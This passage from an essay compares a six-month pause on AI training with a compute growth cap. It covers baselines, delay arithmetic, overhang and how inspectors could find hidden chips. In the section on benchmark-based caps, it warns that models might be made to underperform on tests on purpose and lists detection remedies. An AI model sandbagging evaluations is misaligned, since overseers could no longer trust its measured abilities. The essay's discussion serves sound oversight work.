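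- **Fine-tuned models:** A model built on an earlier one inherits the whole footprint of that model, and any further training adds to it.
- **Combined models:** When a developer joins several models into a single system, their footprints add up.
- **Better algorithms:** If a major innovation divides the compute needed for a given score by *r*, every model trained with it has its footprint multiplied by *r*.

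Suppose a developer in 2026 has a base model with a footprint of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under the limit of 6.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning it with another 4 × 10²² FLOP brings the footprint to 4.04 × 10²⁴, which is within the limit. Joining the base model to a second one of the same size brings the footprint to 8 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. Retraining the base model with the same amount of compute, but using a method that halves the compute required, would also exceed the limit because the footprint doubles.

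Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main run conflicts with the inheritance rule for fine-tuned models. They thought it impractical to measure a model again after every round of fine-tuning. But they were writing about thresholds used to select models for regulators' attention, where a small undercount does little harm. A developer near a hard limit has a strong incentive to exploit an undercount, so a growth cap probably needs something like the inheritance rule, even if it's a nuisance to apply.

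The rule on algorithms changes the proposal most. It turns a limit on compute into a limit on effective compute, so algorithmic progress reduces how much the number of operations can grow. If methods become twice as efficient every year, that adds 0.3 OOM to the footprint. Since the footprint may grow by only 0.2 OOM, the largest run would have to shrink by 0.1 OOM, or about 21%, every year. Nardo does not mention this consequence. How often it would apply depends on which innovations count as "major", and Nardo gives no test for that and no way for a regulator to discover methods that companies keep secret.

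There is still a good reason to have the rule. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how many of a set of known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various limits on compute. It found that limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The limits that might slow it were between a hundredth and a tenth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

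Nardo's limit for 2026 falls in that range if Grok 4 is the comparison. But the paper's limits on operations cover everything a developer computes over a period, while Nardo's applies to each model separately. Under his limit, a company could run as many smaller experiments as it could pay for, and methods would keep improving.

Nardo called the list of rules incomplete and expected that later consultation might replace the footprint. One obvious gap is that, under the rules as written, a small model trained on a larger model's answers would inherit none of the larger model's footprint, because it contains no part of that model.

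### Why the baseline lies in the past

To turn a growth rate into a limit, someone has to choose a starting level. Nardo chose 10²⁴ FLOP on 1 January 2022, about fifteen months before the post appeared. Nardo rejected the natural choice for negotiators, the day they reach agreement, because it would reward anyone who wants a looser limit for stalling.

If training compute is growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and the cap will allow 0.2, each year of delay raises the eventual limit by 0.3 OOM, which doubles the largest permitted run for as long as the cap lasts. At the 0.7 OOM a year that Epoch AI now measures, a year's delay would triple it. If the cap were calculated from a fixed date in the past, nobody would gain by prolonging the negotiations.

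GPT-4 was far above Nardo's limit when OpenAI released it. Nardo used an estimate of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whose logarithm is 25.447. The limit would reach that level when 24 + 0.2 × (*Y* − 2022) = 25.447, which gives *Y* = 2029.24. Nardo converted this to 29 March 2029. Epoch AI's present estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ would bring the date forward to August 2028. The limit rises so slowly that an estimate a third higher delays the date by more than seven months.

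Nardo accepted the result and called the target "an effective moratorium on models exceeding GPT-4 until 2029". The growth cap would have begun as a pause of about six years, twelve times the minimum in FLI's letter. The pause would also have been stricter than FLI's, which left every lab free to train a model as large as GPT-4. Nardo's rule would have limited new models in 2023 to 8% of GPT-4's compute. Google's Minerva, which used about an eighth of GPT-4's compute by FLI's figures, exceeded that limit.

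Nardo thought people would lose little by waiting, because society needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. They would spend those years putting ChatGPT and GPT-4 to use across the economy, which the post calls an "AI Summer Harvest". The argument depends heavily on the five-to-ten-year figure, but the post gives no evidence for it. If companies can absorb new models in two years, people would lose much more by waiting until 2029.

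### Should the limit rise at a fixed rate?

Commenters on Nardo's post questioned most of these choices. One thought that delaying GPT-4 until 2029 would be about the right slowdown, but asked whether the fixed exponential growth was meant to relieve pressure in the AI industry or to make the idea seem more reasonable to policymakers. They preferred a moratorium until researchers had made measurable progress in understanding AI, and said that climate targets do not include a fixed temperature increase per decade.

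Nardo answered that the target *would* be a moratorium until 2029, because GPT-4 had exceeded it. That doesn't answer the objection, because after 2029 the limit would keep rising by 58% a year whether or not anyone understood the models better.

Another commenter gave a better defence, arguing that the limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so if the limit rises too slowly, it becomes ever easier for someone to quickly build a model far beyond the permitted ones, a problem known as overhang. A limit that doubles every 18 months meets the commenter's condition, since doubling under Moore's law takes two years.

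This is a reason for an exponential limit, and even for one near Nardo's rate, but it concerns how hard the limit would be to maintain, not whether people can safely handle larger models every year. It also fits badly with Nardo's own accounting, because the cap keeps up with hardware only if algorithmic gains don't count. If chips improve by 0.17 OOM a year and methods by 0.3, a developer with a constant budget gains 0.47 OOM of effective compute a year, more than double what the footprint allows.

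### Should the limit have started at GPT-4?

One commenter thought a limit set below GPT-4 was hopeless, because everyone who hadn't built a model that large would have to agree to be "2nd-class entities until 2029" while OpenAI kept GPT-4. The commenter compared this to negotiating nuclear non-proliferation when some countries already have the bomb.

Nardo replied that non-proliferation had worked despite that inequality, and repeated the point about delay. The commenter disagreed, arguing that the nuclear powers could threaten other countries with embargo, invasion or annihilation, while owning GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. The commenter added that most of the countries that stayed outside the treaty had built nuclear weapons anyway.

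The commenter's argument is stronger. Nardo's argument about delay shows that the baseline should be a date nobody can move, but OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 already provided such a date when Nardo was writing. Starting there would have kept the protection against stalling and let Google and others reach GPT-4's level at once. It would also have removed most of the initial pause, since the permitted size would always have been about twelve times higher than under Nardo's formula. The six-year halt therefore needs a separate justification.

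Nardo's wording also leaves it unclear whether OpenAI could have kept GPT-4. Nardo wrote that no model above the limit can "exist" in a given year, which, read literally, would have required OpenAI to delete it. The reply about nuclear weapons suggests that Nardo expected existing models to stay.

### Benchmarks in place of compute

Another suggestion was to let the average score on a basket of leading benchmarks rise by no more than a set percentage each year. That would account for gains from fine-tuning and better methods without calculating *r*. Nardo liked the idea and compared the basket to the one economists use to measure inflation, whose contents change as people buy different things. Nardo also suggested a hybrid that would cap training compute directly and use the basket only to adjust the cap.

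The person who proposed the basket found a weakness in it overnight, since developers could branch out into new kinds of task it didn't include. A possible fix was to test large language models on each new task and use their score as everyone's starting level.

A worse problem with the proposal is that a cap on benchmark scores would give developers a reason to score low. Its author thought researchers would report scores accurately because they already compete on benchmarks and journals could refuse papers that exceeded the limit, but that competition rewards high scores. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests. It suggests private benchmarks as one remedy. Another is to train a suspect model further on the tested task, to see whether hidden ability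 emerges. Developers could cheat on an operation count too, but not by making a model underperform.

### Is a target useful without a policy?

Some readers objected that the limit would be hard to enforce, particularly if developers learned to train models across many scattered computers. Nardo replied that the post proposed a target, not a policy for reaching it. Nardo modeled the target on the Paris Agreement's 2°C limit on global warming. Nardo said that limit gave governments and campaigners a clear, measurable goal and a shared idea of success, even though their policies and reasons differed. Nardo deliberately offered no official justification for the 0.2 OOM figure, so that people with different justifications could all support it.

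The comparison between a compute cap and the two-degree warming limit is weaker than it looks, because two degrees is a limit on the harm itself, or something close to it. The Paris Agreement gives the reason for that limit, stating that less warming would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change. Training compute is an input, more like tonnes of coal burned than degrees of warming. Agreeing on which harm to avoid lets people adjust limits on inputs as they learn more. Without that agreement, people who support a compute cap for their own separate reasons have no common way to decide whether 0.2 should become 0.1 or 0.4.

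Such a target could still help developers and governments who want to slow down but don't know what to ask for, because "0.2 OOM a year" is a more definite request than "at some point". One reader thought a plain percentage, such as 50% a year, would be even more definite and that people outside the field could understand it.

### The choices any growth cap has to settle

OpenAI's sentences and Nardo's post can be compared on five choices that anyone drafting a growth cap would face:

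| Choice | OpenAI, February 2023 | Nardo, March 2023 | OpenAI, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Compute for new models | Effective training footprint of each model | Capability at the frontier |
| Rate | Not given | 0.2 OOM a year | "A certain rate per year" |
| Baseline | Not given | 10²⁴ FLOP on 1 January 2022 | Not given |
| Who is covered | The most advanced developers | Everyone | The leading developers |
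| What would change the rate | Not given | Nothing before 2050 | Not given |

A limit on each model leaves a company free to train many models of the maximum size. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) recommends limiting all the compute a company uses for research instead, with a cap on single training runs as a backstop. This would also restrict experiments, but a company could evade it by splitting into several firms. Splitting would not evade Nardo's limit, because the footprint is counted for each model.

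A drafter could tie the cap's growth rate to hardware, as the commenter on Moore's law wanted, or to how fast institutions adapt, which is closer to Nardo's argument about the harvest. These approaches could give different rates. If society takes five to ten years to absorb each large advance, even 58% a year might be too fast, but with a much lower rate, hardware would improve faster than the cap rises.

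The baseline for a growth cap should not depend on the largest training run so far, because a developer that broke the limit would then raise it for everyone else. Kumar and Manning's steady counts suggest that this kind of definition is better suited to reporting rules.

Nardo's limit applies to all of humanity, but it would constrain only the few developers able to reach it. Other developers could keep increasing their compute at full speed until they hit the same limit, so they would catch up with the leaders. A cap on each company's growth relative to its own last model would prevent this, but it would also preserve the leader's advantage permanently.

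A regulator would also have to decide whom to inspect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for extra scrutiny, which is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. Under Nardo's formula, no developer could lawfully use that much compute before 2032, so inspectors would need a threshold well below the cap to detect developers approaching it.

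Nardo's schedule is fixed until 2050. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that the cap's rate should be adjustable because time is most valuable in a "critical window" shortly before dangerous capabilities arrive, and nobody knows when that will be. The cap could tighten when tests show that such capabilities are approaching, and loosen once further preparation stops helping. It could also loosen for a company whose safety case for faster growth has been approved.

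AI Futures Project also proposes that the government measure frontier capabilities and adjust its restrictions to match, but it would restrict how companies divide their compute instead of capping its growth. Unlike OpenAI, it specifies when aggressive slowing should begin. It would start when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The group's members give median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for when that will happen.

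If officials can adjust the rate, developers have a reason to lobby them every year. This resembles Nardo's argument that a movable baseline gives negotiators a reason to stall. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests two ways to reduce officials' discretion. They could publish a schedule in advance that applies unless someone overrides it, or build in automatic circuit-breakers that slow growth when a measurement crosses a set level. With either, most of the bargaining would happen before the cap begins, when developers know less about which of them it will hurt.

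## How much delay would each have caused, and would developers have caught up?

A six-month pause would delay later models by at most six months if it ended on time. A growth cap would delay larger models longer, by several years for a model 100 times the size of GPT-4. Both figures assume that more compute is the only way to improve a model. Better methods would shorten the delays considerably, and developers might also make up lost time once a limit ends.

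### The delay in training compute

Suppose a developer has just trained GPT-4 and wants a model *x* orders of magnitude (OOM) larger. Suppose also that training compute would otherwise grow by 0.5 OOM a year, the round figure from the 2023 debate, and that a growth cap allows 0.2 OOM a year starting from GPT-4. This worked example does not come from FLI or OpenAI.

- **No limit:** The developer gets there in *x* ÷ 0.5 years, or 2*x*.
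- **Six-month pause:** It takes 2*x* + 0.5 years if growth resumes at its old rate.
- **Growth cap:** It takes *x* ÷ 0.2 years, or 5*x*.

The cap causes a delay of 5*x* − 2*x* = 3*x* years, which exceeds six months once *x* is more than one-sixth. Since 10^(1/6) is about 1.5, the cap causes a longer delay than the pause for any model more than about 1.5 times as large as GPT-4.

| Size of model | No limit | Six-month pause | Growth cap | Delay from the cap |
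|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times GPT-4 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 2.5 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 100 times | 4 years | 4.5 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 times | 6 years | 6.5 years | 15 years | 9 years |

At the growth rate Epoch AI now measures, 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, a developer would reach 100 times GPT-4's training compute in 2.9 years with no limit and 3.4 years with a six-month pause. It would still take 10 years under the cap, so the cap's delay rises from 6 years to 7.1. The cap causes a longer delay than the pause for any model trained with more than 1.4 times GPT-4's compute.

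If compute grew more slowly without the cap, the cap would cause less delay. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027. If that happened and developers did not make up for it with more chips, uncapped growth would fall to about 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, and the cap's delay for a 100-fold increase would fall to 6.4 years.

Growth could slow further if the leading laboratories run short of chips to buy. They have been able to expand faster than the world's supply of AI compute because other companies still hold much of it. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which total chip production would limit their growth more directly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by 0.40 OOM a year. If training compute grew at that rate, the cap would delay a 100-fold increase by five years.

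Nardo's own version does not reach GPT-4's level until 2029, which adds about six years to every figure for the cap. A developer could not train a model 100 times larger than GPT-4 until March 2039, compared with March 2033 if the cap had started from GPT-4.

### Which training runs would a pause have stopped?

The example assumes that a developer was ready to train a larger model the day the pause began, but few were in March 2023. Developers rarely publish the dates of their training runs, so outsiders can't be certain which runs were under way between 22 March and 22 September, the six months after the letter's date. Compute estimates can rule out some candidates.

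In Epoch AI's list of large models, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the only model released in the year after GPT-4 with a compute estimate far above GPT-4's. Its estimate is about 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.4 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵. Google said in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training and announced the finished model that December, so a pause on runs larger than GPT-4's would very probably have affected it.

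The other candidates are weaker:

| Model | Estimated compute | Would a threshold at GPT-4's compute have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Very probably |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Too close to tell |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Probably not |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |

The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is only 5% above GPT-4's, well within the error of an estimate based on benchmark scores. OpenAI had also said GPT-5 was not in training. On this evidence, the pause would have stopped one large training run, or possibly two. The list leaves out models that developers abandoned or never announced, so the true number could be higher.

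Even Google need not have stopped on the first day. If regulators had measured power by compute, Google could have trained Gemini until it had used as much compute as GPT-4, about 42% of the way through the run, then saved the partly trained model and finished it after September. The delay would have depended on how far the run had got in March. Under a stricter reading of "more powerful than GPT-4", regulators would have compared the models' abilities, and Google might have had to stop earlier or later, depending on how well the unfinished model performed.

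For everyone else, the six-month delay in the table is an upper limit. A company that planned to start its next large training run in October 2023 could still have spent the summer buying chips and preparing data.

### What a cap starting from GPT-4 would have allowed

Under a growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year from March 2023, the limit would have risen about 5.6-fold by December 2026. The largest permitted training run would then be about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP using Nardo's estimate of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP using Epoch AI's lower estimate.

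The biggest known runs are well above both figures. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly three times the higher limit, but warns that its figures for the model rest largely on vague public statements by the developer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or 10²⁷. That is about six times the higher limit, and the cap would not have allowed it until late 2030 at the earliest.

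If the New York Times figure is right, the record has grown by a little under 0.5 OOM a year since GPT-4, compared with Epoch AI's trend of 0.7. GPT-4 was unusually large for its date, which makes growth measured from it look slow. The old round figure of 0.5 therefore works quite well for a cap that starts from GPT-4, although it is too low for the whole period since 2020.

GPT-4's head start also means that the cap would have done very little at first. By Epoch AI's estimates, the only model released before 2025 that clearly exceeded the cap was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used 1.7 times the limit for its release date. GPT-4o was too close to the limit to tell whether it exceeded it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the limit would have been 3.9 × 10²⁵. The first model to far exceed the cap was Grok-3 in February 2025, at nine times the limit.

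Later growth was uneven too. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, and Epoch AI suggests OpenAI was under too much market pressure to take the time a larger run would have needed. The company's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and a cap on the final training run would not have limited that increase.

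Anthropic's models are the most awkward case for a cap. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI, and some used much less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap starting from GPT-4 would have risen to 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2025 on Nardo's estimate and in August 2026 on Epoch AI's. It would have delayed GPT-6 Astra by more than four years but let Anthropic release most of its 2026 models on time or only months late.

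### Adding algorithmic progress

McCandlish's explanation was that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. To include them, measure progress in effective compute.

Suppose algorithmic progress adds 0.5 OOM a year to effective compute. If raw compute also grows by 0.5 OOM a year, effective compute grows by 1.0 OOM a year. Capping raw compute growth at 0.2 OOM a year reduces that to 0.7. A developer would then need 2.9 years to increase effective compute 100-fold, instead of 2 years without the cap, which is a delay of about ten months. The same cap delays a 100-fold increase in raw compute by six years.

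The delay from the pause would also be shorter, because researchers could keep improving methods on smaller models while it lasted. Developers would lose only the growth in compute, or 0.25 OOM, which is three months of progress at 1.0 OOM a year.

Under a cap on *effective* compute, as in Nardo's footprint rule, the 100-fold gain takes ten years however fast algorithms improve. But if algorithms improve by 0.5 OOM a year and effective compute may rise by only 0.2 OOM, raw compute has to fall by 0.3 OOM, or about half, every year. After ten years, the largest permitted run would use a thousandth of the raw compute allowed at the start, a cut developers would be reluctant to accept.

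Most recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than 0.5 OOM a year, though none measures the quantity directly. *My picture of the present in AI*, an informal assessment from 2026, puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress. If the rest were entirely compute, growing at 0.7 OOM a year, those shares would imply algorithmic progress of 1.05 and 2.8 OOM a year. The essay also counts spending on data in the remainder, so these rates are, if anything, too low. Epoch AI found in 2024 that scale supplied about two-thirds of the improvement over the previous decade, which by the same arithmetic implies a lower rate of 0.35 OOM a year.

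The table applies each rate to a 100-fold gain in effective compute, with raw compute growing by 0.7 OOM a year if nobody limits it:

| Algorithmic progress | No limit | Raw-compute cap of 0.2 OOM | Delay | Yearly fall in raw compute under an effective-compute cap of 0.2 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 OOM a year | 23 months | 44 months | 21 months | 29% |
| 0.5 OOM a year | 20 months | 34 months | 14 months | 50% |
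| 1.05 OOM a year | 14 months | 19 months | 5 months | 86% |
| 2.8 OOM a year | 7 months | 8 months | 1 month | 99.7% |

The delay from a cap on raw compute depends heavily on a number that nobody knows well. The delay would be almost two years under the older estimate of that number and about a month under the highest.

Evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes the lower rows more plausible for 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged in October that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI tools that help researchers. It would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. Including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4 times.

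Suppose effective compute had been growing by 1.2 OOM a year, 0.7 from compute and 0.5 from algorithms. If the total doubled to 2.4 while compute still contributed 0.7, algorithms would contribute 1.7. Multiplying the total by METR's range of 1.3 to 3 instead gives about 0.9 to 2.9 for algorithms, close to the range from the other assessment. This conversion is rough because task scores may not rise in proportion to effective compute, but both sources suggest that 0.5 is now too low, at least for Anthropic.

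Recent models often spend more computation on each answer, so a new model may match an old one's score with less training compute. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress in training therefore comes from this extra computation at the time of use. Developers could still compensate for a cap on training compute in this way, because the cap would leave computation at the time of use unrestricted.

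People also disagree about how much developers have gained by running their chips more efficiently. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to an estimate of up to 20-fold, argues that the gain was closer to twofold, because large training runs use about the same fraction of their chips' peak speed as they did six years ago. This dispute matters less for a cap counted in FLOP, because doing the same operations faster saves a developer time and money but doesn't reduce the count.

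The table treats algorithmic progress as independent of the cap, which it may not be. The findings of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that a cap would slow algorithmic progress too, which would make the delay longer than shown. A cap could instead speed up algorithmic progress and shorten the delay. Researchers who expect five times more compute next year have little reason to work out how much they could do with a fixed amount, and a cap would force them to. Some of the techniques they found might also work at larger scales once the cap was gone.

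That second possibility requires laboratories to be overlooking large savings today. Efficient methods already save them money and let them train better models on the chips they have, so I see little reason for them to wait for a cap before looking for such methods. Anthropic's disclosure also suggests this, since the company reached the frontier with fairly small training runs when no law required it to limit them. I expect a cap would shift some effort towards efficiency but would not uncover many ideas that laboratories had neglected.

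### Would developers catch up after a pause?

So far, we have assumed that growth resumes at its old rate when the pause ends. The main alternative is that developers catch up to the trend they would have followed without a pause, by quickly using the overhang, or spare training capacity, that built up during it.

If training compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, a six-month pause leaves the largest training run 1.8 times smaller than it would have been. If growth then resumes at the old rate, every later model arrives six months late. Developers could avoid a lasting delay by growing compute at twice the usual rate for the six months after the pause, which would fit a full year's growth into half a year.

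Whether developers would catch up depends largely on what happens to chips and money in the meantime. Factories keep making chips during a pause on training, and companies can use them to serve customers until training resumes. Existing products also keep bringing in revenue. But developers learn from each large run how to manage the next, and a company that has trained at 10²⁶ FLOP will probably do better at 10²⁷ than one that jumps there directly. New models also bring in revenue and help with research, so a developer without them has less to invest.

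For the pause FLI requested, the return to trend seems more likely. Six months is too short for developers to cancel many orders for chips or data centres. The 1.8-fold gap in training compute is also small compared with the 70-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so developers would hardly have been held back by not having trained models of an intermediate size. The pause would also have stopped few training runs. Its lasting effect on training compute would therefore probably have been a delay of well under six months, and perhaps close to none.

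Any safety protocols written during the six-month pause would still exist after developers caught up. But catching up could have left researchers with less time to study each model before the next arrived, for example if models improved twice as fast for a while. That time matters most when models are close to becoming dangerous, so an earlier delay may not be worth it if it leads to faster progress at that stage.

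After a five-year pause, the largest run would be about 300 times below the old trend of 0.5 OOM a year. Developers probably could not make up all of that in a single jump, but even part of it would be alarming. Officials who foresaw the jump might extend the pause out of fear, which would add to the overhang and make the next decision about ending the pause harder. Temporary halts sometimes become permanent for other reasons. Germany suspended operation of its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to phase out nuclear power altogether.

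Overhang, the unused capacity that builds up during a pause, speeds up development only if the pause ends or somebody evades it. Critics who expect a pause to last indefinitely therefore need a different objection, such as the benefits people would lose or the difficulty of keeping every country in the agreement.

### When does a growth cap create overhang?

A growth cap also builds overhang whenever developers' capacity to train grows faster than the cap allows. If unrestricted growth is 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and the cap is 0.2, the gap widens by 0.3 OOM, or about twofold, each year. After five years the gap is 32-fold, or more than 300-fold if unrestricted growth is 0.7 OOM a year. If lawmakers then repealed the cap overnight, compute could jump far more than it would at the end of a six-month pause.

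The commenter under Nardo's post who wanted the limit to rise faster than Moore's law argued that training once used a small, steady share of the world's computing power and may one day use a large, steady share. While the share is steady, training compute can grow only as fast as total computing power. During the shift from small to large, it grows faster because companies are moving money into AI. The commenter thought that blocking this shift completely would leave a permanent overhang for someone to exploit, while rushing through it might produce dangerous systems too soon. They preferred to slow growth but gradually close the gap.

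Nardo's cap of 0.2 OOM a year would rise barely faster than hardware improves. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 0.17 OOM a year, so with constant budgets the cap would gain on hardware by only 0.03 OOM a year and take more than thirty years to close a tenfold gap. Budgets have not been constant, though. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by about 0.5 OOM a year.

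Those data centres give a sense of how large the overhang could be. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size a month, and expected Colossus 2 in Memphis to more than double that number by the end of 2026. At 40 runs a month, one site could use in about four days the full December 2026 allowance of a cap starting from GPT-4. In three months it could train a model about 21 times over the limit, if its chips worked as efficiently on one large run as on many small ones.

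These figures overstate the overhang that a real cap would have created, because companies would have built fewer data centres if one had been in place since 2023. The size of the overstatement depends on why companies buy chips. A cap on training would not have stopped anyone from selling AI products, and the chips that run those products can also train models. A developer could also have rented more chips from companies outside the frontier laboratories. If demand for AI services had stayed strong, most of the hardware might have been built anyway.

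One reader replied to the commenter that people should look for ways to live with an overhang as well as avoid one. The reader feared that transformative AI might not need much more compute than companies already had, and thought that stopping defectors could be easier than making such systems safe in a hurry. The commenter conceded that Moore's law might stop being a useful limit once AI helped to design and manufacture chips. Even a cap that matched today's hardware trend could then fall behind actual progress in hardware.

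Regulators could partly control the size of the jump when a cap or pause ends. Instead of abolishing a cap, they could raise it from 0.2 to 0.5 OOM a year, and developers would then use up their spare capacity over several years. A pause could likewise be followed by a growth cap from the day training resumed. Neither arrangement would prevent a jump from better algorithms. The first larger run could use all the improvements researchers had found in the meantime at once, because a schedule written in raw FLOP limits only compute.

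## Can either limit be measured and enforced?

A limit on training is only useful if someone outside the company can tell when the company breaks it. A short pause would be easier to check than a growth cap, because inspectors would only have to check whether companies were doing the banned training, rather than track their compute use for years. But under either limit, inspectors would have to find every large group of AI chips. Both limits also depend on measuring training compute, which is a weaker indicator of a model's abilities than it was in 2023.

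### Checking a pause and checking a cap

Under a pause, inspectors need to know whether anyone is training a model above a set limit, and they can largely determine that by counting chips. Even at full speed, a cluster needs about 4,300 A100s to match GPT-4's estimated training compute in six months. In 2023, inspectors could have ignored any smaller cluster unless its owner linked it to others or started from a partly trained model.

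Chips have since become faster and data centres much larger. About 1,300 H100s could do the same work in six months, and the largest site in Lee's 2025 calculation could do it in a day and a half. Inspectors today could therefore rule out far fewer sites by size, and would have to find out what the chips at the rest were doing.

Inspectors have more to do under a growth cap than under a pause. Developers may lawfully train right up to the cap and have good reason to, so inspectors must measure each large run, not just check that none is happening. If the cap uses something like Nardo's footprint, they must also follow each model through later training. And they must count compute consistently from year to year as chips change. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests converting different chips into a common unit such as "H100-equivalents". Companies would then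 have an interest in the conversion rates, because a rate that undercounted a new chip's compute would loosen the limit for everyone who owned it.

Small errors also matter more under a cap than under a pause. Epoch AI's compute estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which equals about 20 months of permitted growth at 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. A regulator therefore could not enforce yearly steps using outside estimates and would need the companies' own logs. A pause also has borderline cases, such as GPT-4 Turbo, but regulators have to set the threshold only once.

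Countries would first have to agree on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them give thresholds above which they would prohibit training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, compute would take 15 years to grow from the lowest threshold to the highest. One of the proposals with the highest threshold also limits a cluster's speed to 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that speed, a run would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so inspectors could enforce the training limit largely by counting chips.

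A threshold fixed in FLOP also goes out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping all training above a threshold, but acknowledges that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. It proposes that an expert panel revise the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. A pause of several years would therefore need regular measurement, as a yearly cap does, and a threshold that falls as methods improve, so a pause is simpler than a cap mainly when it is short.

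### Finding hidden chips

A developer can evade either limit by training on chips that nobody monitors. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every way of slowing AI, other than switching the chips off, needs an inventory of compute and a verified record of how companies use it. That includes a rule that only requires approval before large training runs, because someone has to check that no unapproved large run is taking place elsewhere.

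*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how the operator of a cluster could prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared work there. The method does not detect undeclared clusters, so the auditor would still need a separate inventory of clusters.

Cloud companies could help enforce a limit when developers rent chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify a government before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers confirm the notice before granting access to enough compute to train it. Developers might avoid this check by renting chips in a country outside the system. Those that own their data centres would have no outside provider to check them.

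The board also considers devices that operators could add to existing data centres, such as tamper-detecting power meters and monitors for the connections between chips. These would measure how hard the chips were working and how much they communicated, but not what they were computing. That might be enough to spot a large training run, which needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a run had exceeded the year's limit by a fifth.

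Chips that report on their own work would provide better evidence, but experts disagree on whether governments could rely on them. According to the board, the most optimistic estimate for checks between rival states is that the chips could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that this cannot be done. Even on the optimistic estimate, a six-month pause would end long before the chips were ready, so inspectors would have to rely on audits, company records and whistleblowers. A growth cap would last long enough to use better tools, though its first few limits would depend on the same weak methods.

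Governments could start working on verification before they agree on any limit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together to develop the technical capacity for them.

### Why training compute has become a weaker measure

Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major regulation of frontier AI, in force or in draft, assumed that progress came mainly from larger *pretraining* runs. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers now have several other ways to improve a model.

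One is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Heim and Koessler put later training at about 1% of the total, but one of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* gives it a separate strict limit of 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for training as a whole. The European Union's threshold covers the "cumulative" compute used for training, but Caputo thinks regulators would have to interpret that word quite broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable.

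Developers could make up for a limit on training by using more compute when the model answers. That compute is harder to include in a limit because it is used after training, and the amount depends on how customers use the model.

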